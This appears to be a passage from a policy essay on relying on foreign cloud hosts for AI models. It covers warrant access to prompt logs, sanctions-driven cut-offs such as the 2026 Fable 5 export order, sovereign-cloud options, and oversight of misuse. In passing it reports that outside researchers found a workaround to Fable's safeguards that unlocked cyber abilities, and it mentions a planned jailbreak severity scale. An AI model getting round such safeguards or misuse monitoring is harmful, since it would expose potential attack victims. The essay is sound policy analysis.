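Investigators with a warrant can obtain only what the host has. AWS has no prompts to hand over if the Dublin hospital uses an older model with zero retention, but it has up to 30 days of prompts if the hospital uses Fable 5.1. AWS also keeps flagged traffic to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days. Investigators, and anyone suing the hospital, can therefore ask for records that exist because of a rule meant to catch spies and extortionists.

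The record may also outlast its deadline. US law lets investigators tell a provider to preserve records for 90 days while they seek a warrant, and to renew the request once. A prompt that was 30 days old when the first request arrived could survive for:

30 + 90 + 90 = 210 days

Such a log can reveal more than the files behind it. A month of prompts from a foreign ministry shows what its analysts wanted to know and when they started asking. Even from a log that records no content, another government could learn that a military unit had triggered 40 cyberattack alerts in a week.

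Some of this information may reach the US government without a warrant. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that when the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable and Mythos, its conditions included a promise by Anthropic to report any malicious activity to the government. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised to notify officials of significant misuse patterns and to show them its threat reports before publication. It did not specify whether these notices would name foreign customers. US privacy law limits the content a provider may volunteer, and an early warning could prevent considerable harm to a victim. But a foreign ministry should assume that the US government could learn of a serious flag on its account.

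### Three cut-offs

| | Prosecutor's email | Nayara Energy | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who lost service | One official of the International Criminal Court | An Indian oil refiner | All users |
| Legal cause | US sanctions, 6 February 2025 | EU sanctions, 18 July 2025 | US export-control order, 12 June 2026 |
| Who cut it off | Disputed | Microsoft | Anthropic, to comply with the order |
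| How long | No published date of return | At least two days, until 30 July 2025 | 19 days for Fable |

President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, in February 2025. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*). Microsoft replied that it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection" and had never suspended its services to the court. It did not specify who had disconnected Khan.

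In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that ending the service was the court's decision, "not Microsoft's", according to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Microsoft later apologised for an "inaccuracy" in that evidence and asked Parliament to correct it, according to a summary of The Register's reporting in Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. The correction makes the court staff's version more believable, though it is not a full account. Either way, the mailbox was turned off because of the sanctions.

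Microsoft, an American host, cut off the Indian refiner Nayara because of EU sanctions. The EU had sanctioned Nayara because the Russian oil firm Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. Nayara, which runs about 8% of India's refining capacity according to S&P Global, blamed the loss of its email and data on Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* dates the cut-off to Monday 28 July, but the Delhi High Court took up Nayara's petition that same day, so the service may well have stopped earlier.

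Microsoft restored all services on 30 July, before the hearing, and said it was talking to the EU about keeping them running. The court closed the case but let Nayara return if the problem recurred, WorldECR (2025) reported. Buying from Microsoft's Indian subsidiary did not protect Nayara. An Indian court may have protected it, since Microsoft reversed its decision within two days of the court's notice, but Microsoft gave no reason. The refinery cut production that month. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a shortage of storage and ships after the sanctions, and Nayara reported no disruption from the lost software.

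The 2026 order had much wider effects. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the US and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests it was probably an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad.

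The order came after researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of Mythos. Anthropic disagrees, saying that the technique exposed only routine defensive work and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the report. Amazon sells Fable to its own cloud customers, so a host's research led to the withdrawal of a product it was hosting.

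Europeans called the order a "kill switch". Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that it was probably a response to a security problem and should not be read as a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. Microsoft's Brad Smith made a similar point in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026). He said the government had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable, Anthropic refused, and export control was the only legal tool for taking it off the market for everybody.

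That may be right about the motive, but only foreigners would have lost access if Anthropic had been able to check passports. The government also let Americans back first, approving Mythos for more than 100 US companies and agencies in late June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), while foreign customers waited. The EU had to negotiate with the White House over access, and its cybersecurity agency was among those cut off (The Next Web, 2026, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*). The Commerce Department has reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

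The order came late on a Friday. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so a hospital could have switched its agent to Claude Opus 4.8 that night if it had already tested the agent on that model. Otherwise, it would have had to spend the weekend testing a replacement.

### Four ways to depend less on a foreign host

US companies offer sovereign regions, run separately from their ordinary clouds. AWS opened one in Germany in January 2026, staffed by EU residents and managed by local companies. Amazon still owns it, so a US court could rule that Amazon controls the data, and the US government could order Amazon to withdraw a model. Outside oversight can continue much as before, but AWS warns that its services may differ in the sovereign region, so a customer should check which monitoring applies.

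Some of these companies also sell versions that run without an outside connection. Google says its disconnected systems, which include AI, are popular in defence and finance. A foreign order would not stop such a system at once, because the software is already installed, but it could stop updates and repairs. The host also loses the ability to monitor misuse in real time, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon's copy of Claude.

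A second approach gives a European company control of the machines while an American one supplies the technology. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's software on machines physically separate from Microsoft's public cloud. The defence company Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology. Google has an observer's seat at S3NS, with no vote or veto. S3NS obtained the SecNumCloud qualification in December 2025 for its infrastructure, platform and container services, but not for finished office software.

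Having a locally owned host run foreign technology gives some legal protection. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud*, a law review article, argues that companies can shelter data from the exclusive reach of US law by changing who manages the cloud. This arrangement gives weaker protection against a cut-off. Judging by the Commerce Secretary's wording when he withdrew the June order, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the order covered re-exports and transfers within other countries. A French host with a licensed copy of Fable would probably have needed US permission to keep serving it. The developer also loses its view across many customers unless the local host passes on its alerts.

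The third remedy is for the customer to hold the encryption keys. If the Dublin hospital alone has the key to its stored records, Amazon can give them to investigators only in encrypted form. The key does not hide prompts while the model is processing them or prevent the service from being cut off. Live checks can continue, but if the hospital also holds the key to its monitoring records, it can stop anyone else from searching past traffic.

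Running an open-weight model on the customer's own machines gives the most complete protection against loss of service and foreign access through a host. Investigators abroad have no host to approach, and nobody can withdraw model weights the customer already has. But this also removes the host's metadata, the developer's classifiers, the 30-day log and the power to suspend an account, so nobody outside can notice misuse.

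The customer usually gives up some capability too, though for some tasks the loss may be small. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, was among the models that matched Fable 5 when Anthropic tested the technique behind the June order. That was one narrow test, so a hospital would have to compare the models on its own work. A European army might be unwilling to use a Chinese model because testing cannot rule out hidden behaviour, and it would then have fewer models to choose from.

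The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, thinks Chinese laboratories almost certainly caught up largely through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If US companies get better at blocking distillation, open-weight models may improve more slowly, and the gap between them and US companies' models could widen.

| | Can US courts demand the data from the host? | Can a US order stop the service? | Outside oversight lost |
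|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign region of a US company | Probably, if the parent controls the data | Yes, though a disconnected copy keeps running | Little, unless disconnected |
| European-owned cloud with US technology | Harder, unless the owner has US ties | It could stop updates and licensed models | The developer's view across customers |
| Customer-held keys | Yes, but stored files are unreadable | Yes | Searches of old content, if the customer withdraws the key |
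| Open-weight model on own machines | There is no host to ask | No | All of it |

For most hospitals, an open-weight model makes more sense as a backup than as a replacement for the hosted model. During the 19 days without Fable, even a somewhat weaker model could have kept the agent running, and the hospital would still have had its host's misuse checks for the rest of the year. The hospital would have to buy or reserve machines for the backup and test it regularly. A backup does not suit a ministry that mainly fears foreign access to its prompts, because those prompts would still be exposed every day that it used the hosted model.

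### Who notices misuse when the host cannot look

The people who want hosting providers to monitor workloads are rarely the customers. They include civilians whose calls an army records and companies attacked through a hospital's stolen login. Microsoft was able to cut off services to an Israeli military unit because the unit was using Microsoft's cloud. An army with its own machines and an open-weight model could have stored the same calls, and no supplier would have been in a position to investigate it or refuse it service.

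States still have good reasons to object. A foreign host answers to a foreign government, as the three cut-offs show, and a host that monitors an army for misuse also learns what the army is doing. Most governments that welcome American monitoring of their neighbours would also refuse to be monitored by China.

National regulators are one alternative. An Irish regulator can inspect a Dublin hospital's logs and compare them with its patient records, which AWS cannot do, and it needs no permission from abroad. For secret work, Britain has an Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose inspectors examine how the intelligence agencies use their surveillance powers. But inspections usually happen after the event, and a regulator in one country can see only part of an attack that runs through accounts in several countries. A regulator is also a weak check on a government that appoints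 its head and sets its budget.

A host, or a local partner such as S3NS, could work faster by employing security-cleared citizens of the customer's country to read flagged prompts on the spot. This would answer most of a bank's or hospital's objections to foreigners reading its prompts. It would work less well when the state itself is suspected of misuse. A reviewer at S3NS who found the French army misusing a model would be reporting on the French state, the largest shareholder in S3NS's parent company, Thales. Such reviewers would need a legal right to go to a judge or a parliamentary committee, and protection from dismissal if they did.

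Shared alert standards could help countries combine what each of them detects. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It rates a technique by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. An agreed scale might have narrowed the June dispute, in which Anthropic and the government judged the same weakness by different measures. But this scale covers weaknesses in models, so someone would have to write an equivalent for customers' conduct.

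With such a standard, a checker in Dublin could tell an Irish authority the category, the severity and whether the apparent victims were abroad. The authority would investigate, and would alert another country only if that country's people were at risk. A treaty could then let that country request the prompts themselves. The agreements allowed under the CLOUD Act, which Britain and Australia have signed, are a useful model. They cover serious crime, require orders to target specific people or accounts, provide for independent review and forbid bulk collection.

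Hospitals, banks and utilities could accept that, because they are usually the victims and would gain from a warning. Armies and intelligence services would not, since even a bare alert can reveal an operation. At most, other countries could realistically ask each state to give one independent domestic body full access to the logs and the power to stop a system, and to publish how often that body used the power.
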